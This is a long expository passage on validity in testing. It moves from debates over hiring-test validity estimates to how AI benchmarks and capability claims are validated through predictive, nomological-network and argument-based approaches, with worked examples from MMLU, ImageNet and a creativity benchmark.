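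In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that the field had overdone this last correction. If an employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores falls to .60 of what it was, and the correction is large. But in the studies Hunter used, the test had played no part in hiring, and most of the people tested were already employees. Selection could narrow their scores only to the extent that the test correlated with whatever the employer had used to choose them. The highest such correlations Sackett and colleagues could find were around .50, and at that level the correction is generally below 10% unless the employer hires fewer than one applicant in ten.

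Hunter's correction raised the estimate by 42%. He had pooled employees from all the jobs and treated the spread of their scores as the spread among applicants for each job. For this to be correct, the original hiring methods would have had to correlate at least .80 with the test. Sackett and colleagues found this implausible and dropped the correction, which alone lowers the estimate to .36. Their final figure is .31 because they also included jobs of every complexity and added later American studies and two European reviews. With that figure, the value of the test in the example above falls from $8,160 to $4,960. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, 2023) reports a figure of .22 for 21st-century data.

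Cucina and Hayes dispute the revision in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*. They argue that the test was a career guidance tool for unemployed people, so the national workforce was a reasonable stand-in for its applicants. They allow that validities may be lower when a single employer hires from its own applicants and judges them by supervisors' ratings. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, still defend the tests for both hiring and admissions.

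The episode is awkward for the view that prediction is the safe, observable part of testing. The correlation of .51 was an estimate that depended on an assumption about applicants whom nobody had tested. Specialists in prediction relied on it for decades, and Sackett and colleagues say they had taught such corrections to their own students. But Sackett and colleagues found the error without any theory of what intelligence is. After their revision, structured interviews ranked first among hiring methods, even though Schmidt and Hunter had thought it less clear what interviews measure. A defender of the predictive view would say the ranking was right to change, because the estimates of how well each method predicts had changed.

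### Forecasting benchmarks from other benchmarks

AI developers already forecast performance without reference to mechanisms. Scaling laws predict a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it learned from. In the common form that Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give, the error is roughly

L(s, t) = E + A/s^α + B/t^β

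where s is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), t is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate. E is the error that would remain however large s and t became. Fitting such a curve usually means training many models of different sizes, which is expensive, and the error it predicts is typically the error in predicting text, whereas users care about tasks.

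Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models instead of training new ones. The method reduces each model's scores on many benchmarks to a few numbers. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that it uses principal component analysis, which forms weighted sums of the scores that keep as much of the variation as possible. The scaling law then uses these sums in place of model size. Families of models differ in how efficiently they convert computing power into capability, but the same kind of curve relates capability to performance in all of them. Ruan reports that several abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models follow a smooth S-shaped curve that can be predicted from smaller models. The method also predicted how well GPT-4, a leading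 model of 2023, would perform as an agent from its scores on simpler tests.

The "capabilities" in this method are weighted sums of test scores, so they are intervening variables in MacCorquodale and Meehl's strict sense. Ruan can use them to forecast even if nothing inside the models corresponds to them.

Cai and colleagues criticise the method on its own terms, saying that it fits poorly and predicts weakly because it needs a separate scaling coefficient for every pairing of a family with a benchmark. They use latent variables instead. In their model, the skills of language model i in family l are

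θ_i = α_l + βᵀx_i

and its expected score on benchmark j is

γ_j + (1 − γ_j) / (1 + exp(−(λ_jᵀθ_i + b_j)))

x_i contains features such as size and amount of training text, β is how much those features help, and α_l is what the family shares apart from those features. The loading λ_j works much as in the one-factor model, b_j is higher for easier benchmarks, and γ_j is the score from guessing.

In a simple example, a test measures one skill and has four options per question, so γ is 0.25, with λ = 1 and b = 0. Two models have the same size and training data, which contribute 0.5 to θ. The first comes from a family with α = 0.5, so its θ is 1 and its expected score is about 80%. The second comes from a family with α = −0.5, so its θ is 0 and its expected score is 62.5%. Once researchers have estimated these quantities, they can forecast an untested model's score and put an interval around the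 forecast. Cai and colleagues fitted the equations to hundreds of models on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard and found that separate patterns for different skills described the results better than one overall law.

Cai and colleagues also want each dimension of θ to stand for a recognisable capability, such as mathematical reasoning, but the equations don't determine a unique set of dimensions. One can mix the dimensions into new ones, adjust the other quantities to match, and get exactly the same fit to any data. The researchers therefore pick "anchor" benchmarks and assume that each measures only one skill. The forecasts would be equally good under any mixture, but the name "mathematical reasoning" depends on the choice of anchors. Someone who strictly holds the predictive view would keep the forecasts and treat the names as convenient labels. Fitting a leaderboard can't establish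 how well such forecasts hold up on unfamiliar tasks, which has to be tested.

### What a model would do if it tried

Someone who holds the predictive view can still use the word "capability" without treating capability as a hypothetical construct. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes Harding and Sharadin as holding that a model has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". This is a claim about what would happen under certain conditions, and it names no mechanism, much like the claim that a wire has a resistance of 3 ohms.

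To test such a claim, an evaluator has to choose occasions on which the model could show the capability and say what would count as success. If succeeding nine times in ten counts as reliable, then models A, B and C can all add three-digit numbers, including C, which uses a stored table. Harding and Sharadin allow an evaluator to define success partly by internal states, for instance by requiring the model to represent some property of the question. The evaluator then has to state that requirement openly, which the psychoanalysts failed to do with libido.

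*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two other definitions of capability. Under the first, a model has a capability over a stated domain if its outputs there approximately match the right function. C can therefore add over three-digit numbers, which implies nothing about four-digit ones. Under the second, a model can add if any circuit in it can perform addition, even if that circuit is never active. This definition is of little use to the shop because a model could meet it and still get every sum wrong.

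Harding and Sharadin's account is hard to apply because it relies on the word "tried". They treat language models as non-agents, so trying can't simply mean what it means for a person. If a model answers a sum with a joke, it may be unable to add, or the prompt may not have got it to attempt the sum. Evaluators can change the prompt, or the software that splits text into units before the model processes it, and see whether the sums come out right. That may reveal a capability that the first attempt hid, but a shop that uses the model on invoices won't keep rewording its prompts, so it needs to know how often the model will succeed under the shop's own conditions. A model can therefore have a capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense and still be a bad choice, and someone who wants forecasts should test under conditions close to those of use.

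### Whether the criterion is any good

If a score gets its validity from a criterion, the criterion itself needs to be justified. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that researchers need to investigate construct validity whenever no criterion is accepted as entirely adequate to define the quality in question. For example, Cucina and Hayes complain that the revised estimates for hiring tests rely on supervisors' ratings without any examination of the ratings' own construct validity.

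The choice of performance measure makes a large difference. In a reanalysis of data that Hunter had collected, Cucina and Hayes found that general ability correlated .27 with supervisors' ratings and .49 with hands-on performance tests, after the same kind of correction for criterion error. Their figures from a US Army project are further apart, at .15 for a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers and .65 for general soldiering proficiency. The Army comparison is less clean, because the proficiency measure included written tests of job knowledge, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on another. Still, either pair of figures makes it hard to speak of a single predictive validity for an ability test.

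Correcting for attenuation doesn't help here, since it adjusts only for random error. If all supervisors overrate cheerful employees, their ratings will agree and look reliable, and the correction won't remove the favouritism.

Defenders can reply that the demand for validation stops once the criterion is something people want for its own sake. The shop wants the correct totals themselves, and it can count them. The same goes for Freiesleben's tax forms, as long as someone can check whether the model filled them in properly. This reply seems right for outcomes of that kind, but it works much less well for "good research assistant" or "sound legal judgement", where any criterion would be somebody's rating or another test.

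Most of the AI forecasting described above is in the second position. Ruan predicts results on agent tasks from those on simpler tests, and Cai and colleagues predict scores on a leaderboard. Kearns observes that users don't much care how a system does on a particular mathematics benchmark, because they want to know whether it can do mathematics. Successfully predicting one benchmark's scores from others shows that the scores are correlated, but not that any of them predicts what users want to know.

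### When the cause of a correlation goes away

A correlation can also hold for years because of a third factor and then fail when that factor changes. Kearns argues that the capabilities researchers extract from benchmark scores are often stand-ins for model size. Suppose larger models do better on both the addition test and the shop's invoices because they do better at most things. Large models score 95% on the test and get 94% of invoices right, while small ones get 60% and 58%. Then a developer trains a small model on thousands of sums in the style of the test. It scores 95% but still gets 58% of the invoices right, even though the shop's past records supported a forecast of about 94%.

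Something like this may have happened with hiring tests, if the drop from .31 to .22 reflects a real change in work and not just different samples and methods. Cucina and Hayes find the drop paradoxical, because the tests predict better in complex jobs and, in their view, jobs have become more complex. Without an explanation of why the tests predicted performance, it is hard to tell whether the figure will keep falling.

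The natural reply is that failed predictions can be addressed by testing and improving predictions. The shop can keep checking scores against invoices and stop using the test if the two diverge. Researchers can also look for likely failures in advance. Kearns built a statistical model that separates size from capability and allows for measurement error, and reports that it predicted scores on out-of-distribution benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did. That improvement required no knowledge of the models' internals. Knowing the mechanism would not guarantee accurate predictions either, as Lee and colleagues' translation example showed.

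Checking forecasts as one goes along is reasonable for invoices, where the first few errors do little harm, but people need grounds for trusting a forecast before testing it when the first error would be very harmful or the outcome takes years to appear. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire whose questions were originally chosen because they distinguished psychiatric patients from other people. Later researchers tried to describe the personality that went with each pattern of scores, so that clinicians could predict outcomes that no study had yet covered. Someone who holds the predictive view can accept this and say that constructs are worth having when they improve forecasts. But they then give up the idea that users of a score never need to care what underlies it, because users will need to whenever they put the score to a new use.

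## The view that a capability is defined by its relations to others

A name like "arithmetic ability" leads people to expect things that nobody has tested. A shop owner who hears that a model is good at arithmetic may trust it with percentage discounts as well as invoice totals. On the network view, these expectations give the name its meaning, and a test is valid if its scores confirm them.

### Why one criterion is not enough

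Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for psychologists who had no satisfactory criterion to check a test against. Suppose researchers treat counting the dots in a printed figure as a sign of compulsive rigidity, and check it against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he straightened a crooked desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl see no reason to trust the blotter-straightening more than the dot-counting. Both are small samples of the behaviour that "rigid" covers, and checking the psychiatrist against another criterion would raise the same question about that criterion.

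A test can also become better than the criterion that first supported it, so validity can't simply be agreement with that criterion. People used to tell hot from cold by touch, and they first accepted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt. But observers agreed more about the readings than about how hot things felt, and melting points measured with thermometers were more regular. Now nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. Intelligence tests had a similar history. Alfred Binet's scale won acceptance because it tended to agree with schoolteachers' judgments. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would look for whatever was holding back the child's schoolwork or misleading the teachers.

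### What a network contains

Cronbach and Meehl call the interlocking laws of a theory a nomological network. A law can connect two observable quantities, a construct and an observable quantity, or two constructs, and it may hold only on average. Some of the laws must involve observable quantities, because otherwise no data could count against the theory.

A network for "ability to add" might include three laws: models that do better on sums in digits also do better on sums in words; models with more ability to add get more invoice totals right; and models with more ability to add tend to have more ability to multiply, since long multiplication ends with a sum. An evaluator could also include a law about four-digit sums, which model C would break because it relies on a stored table.

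On this account, models A and B have the same ability to add if they stand in the same relations, even if they get their answers differently. The network can still include mechanisms. For example, one of its laws might be that disabling the part of a model that holds the carry lowers its scores on sums with carries. A causal intervention that tests this law would then provide evidence about validity. At the time, Cronbach and Meehl regarded links to neuroanatomy as a rather minor kind of validity claim, but they recommended watching how people work through a test, because if students fail a mathematics test by misreading the questions, their low scores don't show that they are weak at mathematics.

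Their main example is an imaginary test X, which correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. Further studies then find that X correlates .45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The last two results make ambition an unlikely explanation, so they support the anxiety interpretation as much as the higher correlations do.

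Correlations can also put limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose a theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of .40 is .16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity as defined. If the test also correlates .60 with success on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, the square of .60 gives a tentative lower limit of 36% for the share that reflects creativity. That share would be between 36% and 84%.

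### When a prediction fails

Suppose an evaluator tests forty models and finds no relation between their addition scores and their multiplication scores. The addition test may measure something else, such as skill at following formatting instructions. The proposed law linking the two abilities may be wrong, perhaps because these models multiply without adding up partial products. Or the study may be flawed, perhaps because the multiplication test was so hard that every model scored close to zero. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish these three possibilities, and the evaluator cannot tell from the failed prediction alone which is correct.

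Earlier evidence can help the evaluator decide whether to revise the test or the law. If many different studies support the law, the evaluator should doubt the test. If the test has a long record of successful predictions, the law is more likely to be wrong. Either revision needs fresh data, because anyone can revise a network to fit existing results. Cronbach and Meehl allow a test's developer to take the risk of assuming that the theory is wrong, but they say a user should stop relying on the test until somebody has resolved the conflict.

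### Telling a capability from a test format

Two tests can also agree because they share a format. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring each of at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement, or none, between measures of different traits.

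The invented table below shows correlations across a group of models tested on arithmetic and vocabulary, each in a multiple-choice and a written version. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Arithmetic, multiple choice | Vocabulary, multiple choice | Arithmetic, written | Vocabulary, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | (.90) | | | |
| Vocabulary, multiple choice | .55 | (.88) | | |
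| Arithmetic, written | .62 | .25 | (.91) | |
| Vocabulary, written | .22 | .60 | .50 | (.89) |

The two arithmetic tests correlate .62 and the two vocabulary tests .60, which is the convergent evidence. Both correlations should exceed those between tests that share neither capability nor format (.25 and .22), and they easily do. They should also exceed those between tests of different capabilities in the same format (.55 and .50), but they do so only narrowly. Arithmetic and vocabulary appear closely related when both tests are multiple choice and only loosely related when the formats differ, so much of the .55 comes from the shared format. Campbell and Fiske also ask for the same pattern of correlations between traits across methods, but checking that requires at least three traits.

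Few of the real tables they collected looked this good. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated .74, while the courtesy ratings correlated only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Other tests failed because they correlated too highly with tests of something else. Three parts of a social intelligence test correlated between .23 and .31 with each other, but between .31 and .48 with the matching parts of a test of mental alertness. These correlations give no reason to regard social intelligence as a separate trait.

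Random error lowers some correlations in such a table more than others, so comparing them can be misleading. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* therefore keeps Campbell and Fiske's logic but applies it to correlations between latent variables, which are corrected for measurement error.

### Freiesleben's proposal for language models

Freiesleben recommends the network view for language models partly because it doesn't require capabilities to exist as internal attributes, and he thinks nobody can currently show that they do. He also argues that people interpret "reasoning" in a model as they would in a person and infer related capabilities from it. A network would make those inferences explicit so researchers could test them.

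Freiesleben's example uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which many psychologists regard as the best supported theory of its kind. He describes it as having three levels. The lowest consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence, and the middle one of broad capabilities, such as reasoning, working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and processing speed. The top level is a general factor that explains why people who do well in one capability tend to do well in the others. Freiesleben takes no position on whether the general factor is real. The theory matters to him because it predicts which scores should correlate.

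He starts by defining the network before anyone writes test items. Reasoning becomes a weighted combination of inductive tasks like sequence continuation, deductive tasks like syllogisms, and planning tasks that need a search over several steps. The definition also includes how reasoning relates to other capabilities. In his simplified version, it should correlate positively with working memory and not at all with emotional intelligence. Defining the network first makes researchers less likely to test whatever data they have and leave out half of the construct.

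The next step is to design a benchmark for each task. The items have to represent the whole task, so a benchmark for sequence continuation can't contain only number series; it also needs sequences such as "Monday, Wednesday, Friday". Two independently built benchmarks for the same task should give consistent results. If a score is supposed to predict a practical outcome, researchers have to check that it does. Published intelligence tests can guide the design, but evaluators can't use them unchanged, because the items and their answers may be in a model's training data.

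Researchers then combine the task scores into capability scores. For example, if the weights were 0.5 for sequences, 0.3 for syllogisms and 0.2 for planning, a model that scored 80%, 60% and 40% on these tasks would get 66% for reasoning. Researchers compute such scores for every model on a leaderboard and check whether reasoning correlates with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence, as the network requires.

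The last step is to resolve any conflict between the benchmark results and the network of relations that defines the capability. Freiesleben grants that there is no straightforward way to do this. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since AI researchers have only recently begun to validate them. Revising the network instead would change what "reasoning" means.

His example of a conflict is a language model that scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, a profile he says some studies report. This profile is consistent with a correlation between the two capabilities, though it would surprise anyone who expected the model to resemble a person. If three models score 80, 85 and 90 on reasoning and 20, 25 and 30 on working memory, the scores correlate perfectly across the models, even though each model scores far higher on reasoning. The network would need a further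 law about the levels of the two scores, and a common scale for comparing them, to rule out the profile.

### A test case in creativity

Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *AGC-Bench*, ran a discriminant test to find out whether language models have a general creative ability and whether it is anything more than reasoning. They gave 83 models 67 sets of text tasks and grouped the results into six domains, including brainstorming, storytelling and humour. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in the domain scores, and every domain had a loading of at least .87 on it.

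To separate this factor from reasoning, Beaty and colleagues used 500 letter-string puzzles. A familiar puzzle of this type asks what "ijk" becomes if "abc" changes to "abd". Their puzzles used shuffled alphabets and unfamiliar symbols, so that a model would have to apply the rule rather than rely on having seen the alphabet. They then subtracted from each domain score the part predicted by the model's puzzle accuracy, and repeated the analysis on what was left. One factor still accounted for 76.8% of the variance in 82 models (one other model had no puzzle results).

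The two percentages are shares of different totals, because the subtraction had already removed some of the variance. Overall creativity scores correlated .53 with puzzle accuracy, so by Cronbach and Meehl's rule they share about 28% of their variance with this one test. Beaty and colleagues put the consistency of the six domains after the subtraction at .91 in their main text and .94 in an appendix, both high.

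A more serious limit is that Beaty and colleagues removed only the kind of reasoning measured by letter puzzles. The creativity scores had a rank correlation of .55 with the puzzles but .77 with a general intelligence index that combines public benchmarks, and they did not report repeating the factor analysis with that index removed. What remained after the subtraction could therefore be mostly general capability that the puzzles don't capture. They accept that creativity draws on reasoning and knowledge, and claim only that it isn't reducible to either. Their analysis is evidence that creativity isn't reducible to the reasoning the puzzles measure, but it leaves open whether creativity is reducible to general capability.

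The result looks weaker still by Campbell and Fiske's comparison, which expects a creativity test to agree better with another creativity test than with a test of something else. Beaty and colleagues also scored 80 models on five separate creative tasks, using measures of novelty and diversity. The two creativity measures ranked the models with a correlation of .56, lower than the .77 between the main measure and the intelligence index. Gemini 2.5 Flash came 14th of 80 on the main measure and last on the other. The samples differ slightly and the five tasks favour novelty, so this doesn't show that the benchmark measures general intelligence.

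They also ran an experiment in which asking 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised scores by 1.40 standard deviations of the within-model change. Switching on extended reasoning in ten other models raised them by only 0.34. This is better evidence than another correlation because the researchers changed something and measured the effect on scores. But they used the five-task measure, which rewards novelty, and a model told to be creative will presumably give more novel answers.

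### Whether correlations can show what a test measures

Borsboom and colleagues object that no amount of correlation establishes what a test measures. Freiesleben concedes that a good fit between scores and network does not meet their standard. He replies that if a capability does cause the scores, it will also produce systematic correlations, so the fit is at least a necessary condition for such a cause. If there is no such cause, the fit still partly justifies describing models in words borrowed from human psychology.

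The first half of this reply needs qualifying because, as Cronbach and Meehl had already noted, two tests of the same construct can fail to correlate if a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. The second half justifies only a way of talking, and Borsboom and colleagues mean more than that by measurement.

Laws about correlations alone can fail to identify what a score measures. Suppose that a network defines height as something that correlates with arm length and shoe size but not with eye colour. Readings from a bathroom scale would probably satisfy all three laws, yet the scale measures weight. A fourth law, that putting on a heavy rucksack leaves height unchanged, would rule out the scale because the rucksack raises its reading. Cronbach and Meehl's networks allow such a law, because they count a score's stability under experimental changes as evidence. Freiesleben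 describes networks as sets of statistical constraints on benchmarks, and that version is more open to this objection than the original. Evaluators could strengthen it by adding laws about what should happen to each score when someone changes the prompt, the training or a part of the model.

### Whether the networks are tight enough

The other objection concerns meaning. Borsboom and colleagues suspect that few psychological terms, if any, have networks that pick them out unambiguously. Cronbach and Meehl had already conceded that psychology works with "crude, half-explicit formulations" and that nobody would know precisely what anxiety is until they knew all the laws about it.

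In Freiesleben's simplified network, reasoning correlates with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence. If working memory is also independent of emotional intelligence, swapping the names "reasoning" and "working memory" leaves every relation between the capabilities unchanged. Only the tasks assigned to each name then distinguish the two. Much of the meaning of "reasoning" therefore comes from somebody's judgement that syllogisms belong under it, a judgement the correlations were supposed to check.

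Freiesleben answers that richer networks would do better. He cites research on language models suggesting that in many practical contexts the relations between terms are enough to characterise them. He also blames psychology's thin networks on the difficulty of giving the same people many different tests, whereas evaluators can easily run another benchmark on the same models. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* gives some support for blaming practice. It complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* instead proposes replacing nomological networks with pragmatic theories, judged by how well they explain.

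But easy testing solves only part of the problem. Running a thousand benchmarks on a hundred models yields about half a million correlations between benchmarks, but researchers still have to say in advance which ones should be high and why. Cronbach and Meehl complained about a shortage of such laws. If researchers learn the network from the same scores they use to validate the benchmarks, it is guaranteed to fit, so the fit is no evidence that the benchmarks are valid.

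### A human theory for machines

Freiesleben acknowledges that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes people and that its relations may not hold for language models. He defends it as a mature starting point that keeps "reasoning" close to its everyday meaning, but expects that researchers may have to revise it.

Some of the relations found in people seem to differ in models. Beaty and colleagues also gave their five creative tasks to people, and compared 201 of them with 80 models. Scores on the five tasks were more consistent with each other among the models (.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency) than among the people (.42). The difference was statistically significant, though five is a small number of tasks. A network that kept creative skills as separate as they are in people would therefore fit the models badly. The prediction that reasoning and emotional intelligence are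 independent may also fail, if larger models do better at both.

An evaluator who found such a failure would have to decide whether to reject the benchmarks or change the network. Freiesleben at first advises blaming the benchmarks, but that could mean discarding sound tests because models aren't organised like people. Changing the network would fit it to the models, but people would then no longer be justified in drawing their usual inferences from the word "reasoning", and he started with a human theory to keep those inferences. He doesn't say how much of the network can change before the capability needs a different name.

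## The view that the evidence needed depends on the claim

On the argument view, validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it, so whether an addition test is valid depends on the conclusion or use in question. Validation starts from a claim, such as "this model will get our totals right," and looks for evidence that bears on it. A shop owner can find out whether that claim is true before anyone settles what "ability to add" means. A teacher who wants to say that the model carries digits starts from the same 90% score but needs different evidence.

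This view goes back at least to Cronbach and Meehl. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes them as saying that researchers validate "only a principle for making inferences" and never a test. In 1989, Samuel Messick developed the view into a general account of validity. Freiesleben summarises Messick as holding that background assumptions, related research and even the ethical consequences of using a score bear on whether the score justifies a conclusion.

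In Michael Kane's 2013 version, the evaluator first states the conclusion and the conditions under which the score would support it, then checks whether those conditions hold. In the shop's case, one condition is that the invoices resemble the sums on the test. If a third of the invoices contain four-digit amounts, the condition fails, and the owner can either collect more evidence or limit the claim to three-digit invoices. Kane compares the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, because one weak step can undermine the conclusion even if the others are sound.

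### Five sources of evidence

The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish, recognises five sources of validity evidence. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies them to language models. For the addition test, they might raise these questions:

| Source of evidence | Question about the addition test |
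|---|---|
| Content | Do the 200 sums cover the range of three-digit sums, with and without carries? |
| Response processes | Does the model get its answers in the way the claim assumes? |
| Internal structure | Do models that miss one sum with a carry tend to miss others? |
| Relations to other variables | Do models with higher scores get more invoices right? |
| Consequences | What happens when shops choose models by this score? |

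"Internal structure" means the pattern among the answers, which an evaluator can study without examining the model's internals. Interpretability findings count as evidence about response processes, the steps a test-taker uses to reach an answer. If disabling one part of model A makes it omit carries, that is evidence for the teacher's claim.

Lin uses "mechanistic substitution" for cases where a model produces the expected answer by a different process from the one the interpretation of the score assumes. In one of Lin's examples, the test-taker reads about a character who says something tactless and has to work out what the character knew. LLaMA2-70B, which did poorly on most related tests, beat both people and GPT-4 on this one. It strongly tended to say that characters were ignorant, which happened to be the right answer. When researchers added stories that implied the character did know,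 the model failed to adjust.

Low scores can mislead too. One paper attributed models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, to a basic limit on their reasoning. A later critique argued that some of the models had reached a cap on answer length, and that some items in a companion puzzle had no solution.

In both cases, researchers learned about the response process by examining or changing the test. Interpretability adds to this evidence and is most useful when different processes would give the same answers on every item the evaluator can think of.

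Lin also counts next-token prediction, the production of text one small unit at a time, as a case of mechanistic substitution. This example is less convincing because the term describes what a model outputs without specifying how the model computes it. A model can predict the next digit of a sum by carrying, by combining partial rules or by looking it up in a table. To show that a model has substituted one process for another, researchers have to find out which process it uses.

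### Processes and correlations

In 1983, the psychologist Susan Embretson named the two main kinds of evidence. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that produce the answers, and nomothetic span concerns what the scores correlate with.

A test can be strong on nomothetic span and weak on construct representation, or the reverse. Hiring tests have a useful nomothetic span, since their scores correlate with job performance, but psychologists know much less about how people arrive at the answers. Suppose instead that researchers understood exactly how every model did the sums on a test of simple carrying, and every model scored between 98% and 100%. The test's construct representation would be excellent, but its scores would vary so little that they could predict hardly anything.

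Researchers can study construct representation by looking at which items are hard. Models A and B have equal scores but fail on different kinds of sums, so an evaluator can tell them apart by sorting their wrong answers by kind, without examining their internals.

### An audit of MMLU

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, apply this approach to one of the best-known AI benchmarks. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and people often read its single accuracy figure as a measure of general capability. Paquin and Jain took the answers of 1,000 models with publicly available weights, about 14 million responses in all, and estimated each question's difficulty with this equation:

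P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ_j − b_i)))

Here θ_j is the model's ability, b_i is the question's difficulty, and a_i is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a_i is 1, a model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2.

They then used fixed rules to extract nine features from each question's text, such as how rare its words are, the share of names in it and how long a chain of reasoning it seems to require. Finally, they tested whether these features predicted difficulty in the same way for the 3,153 science and mathematics questions as for the other 10,889. If the whole test drew on one process, the same features should make questions hard in both groups.

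The clearest difference concerned names of people, places and other particular things. A higher share of names went with greater difficulty in science and mathematics but made no difference elsewhere. Paquin and Jain suggest that names in a science problem are constraints to keep track of, while names in other subjects help a model recall facts. This is plausible, but the analysis doesn't test it.

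This was the only one of the nine differences to pass their strictest checks. Questions from the same subject resemble each other, so the effective sample is closer to 57 subjects than to 14,042 questions. When Paquin and Jain applied the strictest correction for this, the combined test of all nine differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.060). The features explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty across the whole benchmark. Even a neural network that processed the full text of each question and its answer options predicted only about 13% of that variation.

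Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly measures factual retrieval and not reasoning, which is a stronger claim than their results support. They estimate that ability in science and mathematics correlates .965 with ability in the other subjects. That is reliably below 1, but the two abilities still share about 93% of their variance. As Paquin and Jain acknowledge, this grouping of subjects is also a rough stand-in for the contrast between reasoning and recall, because it counts college biology as reasoning and formal logic as recall.

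The practical effect is also uncertain. Of the 50 models with the highest overall scores, 11 fell outside the top 50 for science and mathematics. But choosing the same number of questions at random would displace about seven, and choosing whole subjects at random would displace about 11.

One of Paquin and Jain's checks shows how a statistical artefact can look like evidence about processes. Stronger models at first seemed to lose far more accuracy than weaker ones as the chain of reasoning got longer, with a correlation of −.77 between ability and sensitivity to length. But with four options per question, a weak model can get about 25% by guessing, so it has less accuracy to lose. Simulated models with no real such tendency produced a correlation of −.90. Once Paquin and Jain included guessing in the equation, only a small effect remained.

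The audit gives some reason to doubt that a single process produces an MMLU score. It doesn't identify the processes involved or show whether closed frontier models behave the same way.

### Writing the argument down

Freiesleben prefers the network view for defining capabilities, but he has also helped to develop the argument view. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express an inference from benchmark scores as

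M(F) ∧ A → I

F is a set of models, M(F) is their measured scores, A is a set of assumptions and I is the conclusion. The formula means that if the scores and assumptions are correct, the conclusion follows. Researchers usually report M(F) and I, so validation mostly consists of stating and checking A.

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a procedure of four steps from educational testing:

1. Define the intended conclusion.
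2. Specify the conditions that would make it follow from the scores.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports, and repeat the process if necessary.

They illustrate the procedure with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The best reported error rate on it fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress on image classification in general. That conclusion follows only if the results hold for new photographs of the same kind, they carry over to other collections, and the benchmark represents the task well.

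When another group built a new test set by following ImageNet's original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Other collections showed a similar pattern. The scoring rule was also generous, because it gave each model five guesses, so a model that labelled a miniature schnauzer as "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" got full marks. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore limit the conclusion to rankings. A model that does better on ImageNet will probably do better on other photographs too, but nobody should expect the same error rate. They needed no evidence about the networks' internals for this conclusion.

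Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about an outcome that evaluators can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook, from claims about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. A high score on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is reasonable evidence of accuracy on the textbook questions but much weaker evidence of expert-level reasoning, which also involves abilities such as common sense. A benchmark that fails to measure reasoning can therefore still support a narrower claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a version for policymakers, reduces the approach to three questions about what someone claims, what they tested and whether the test supports the claim.

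Salaudeen and colleagues use five types of validity, none of which is based on response processes. For a claim about reasoning, they ask for evidence that the test covers the parts of reasoning and that its results agree with those of other reasoning tests and differ from those of memory tests. An evaluator could provide all this evidence using only the model's answers. Lin, by contrast, wants evidence from all five sources in the *Standards*, including response processes, before researchers apply psychological labels to a model.

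Lin also requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. A researcher who uses a model to find signs of anxiety in patients' diaries needs to show that its classifications are accurate and stable. To claim that a model simulates anxious people, the researcher must show that its answers match theirs and keep matching them when the prompt changes. Only the most ambitious claim, that the model helps to explain how anxiety works in people, strictly requires the model's internal processes to be informative about human ones.

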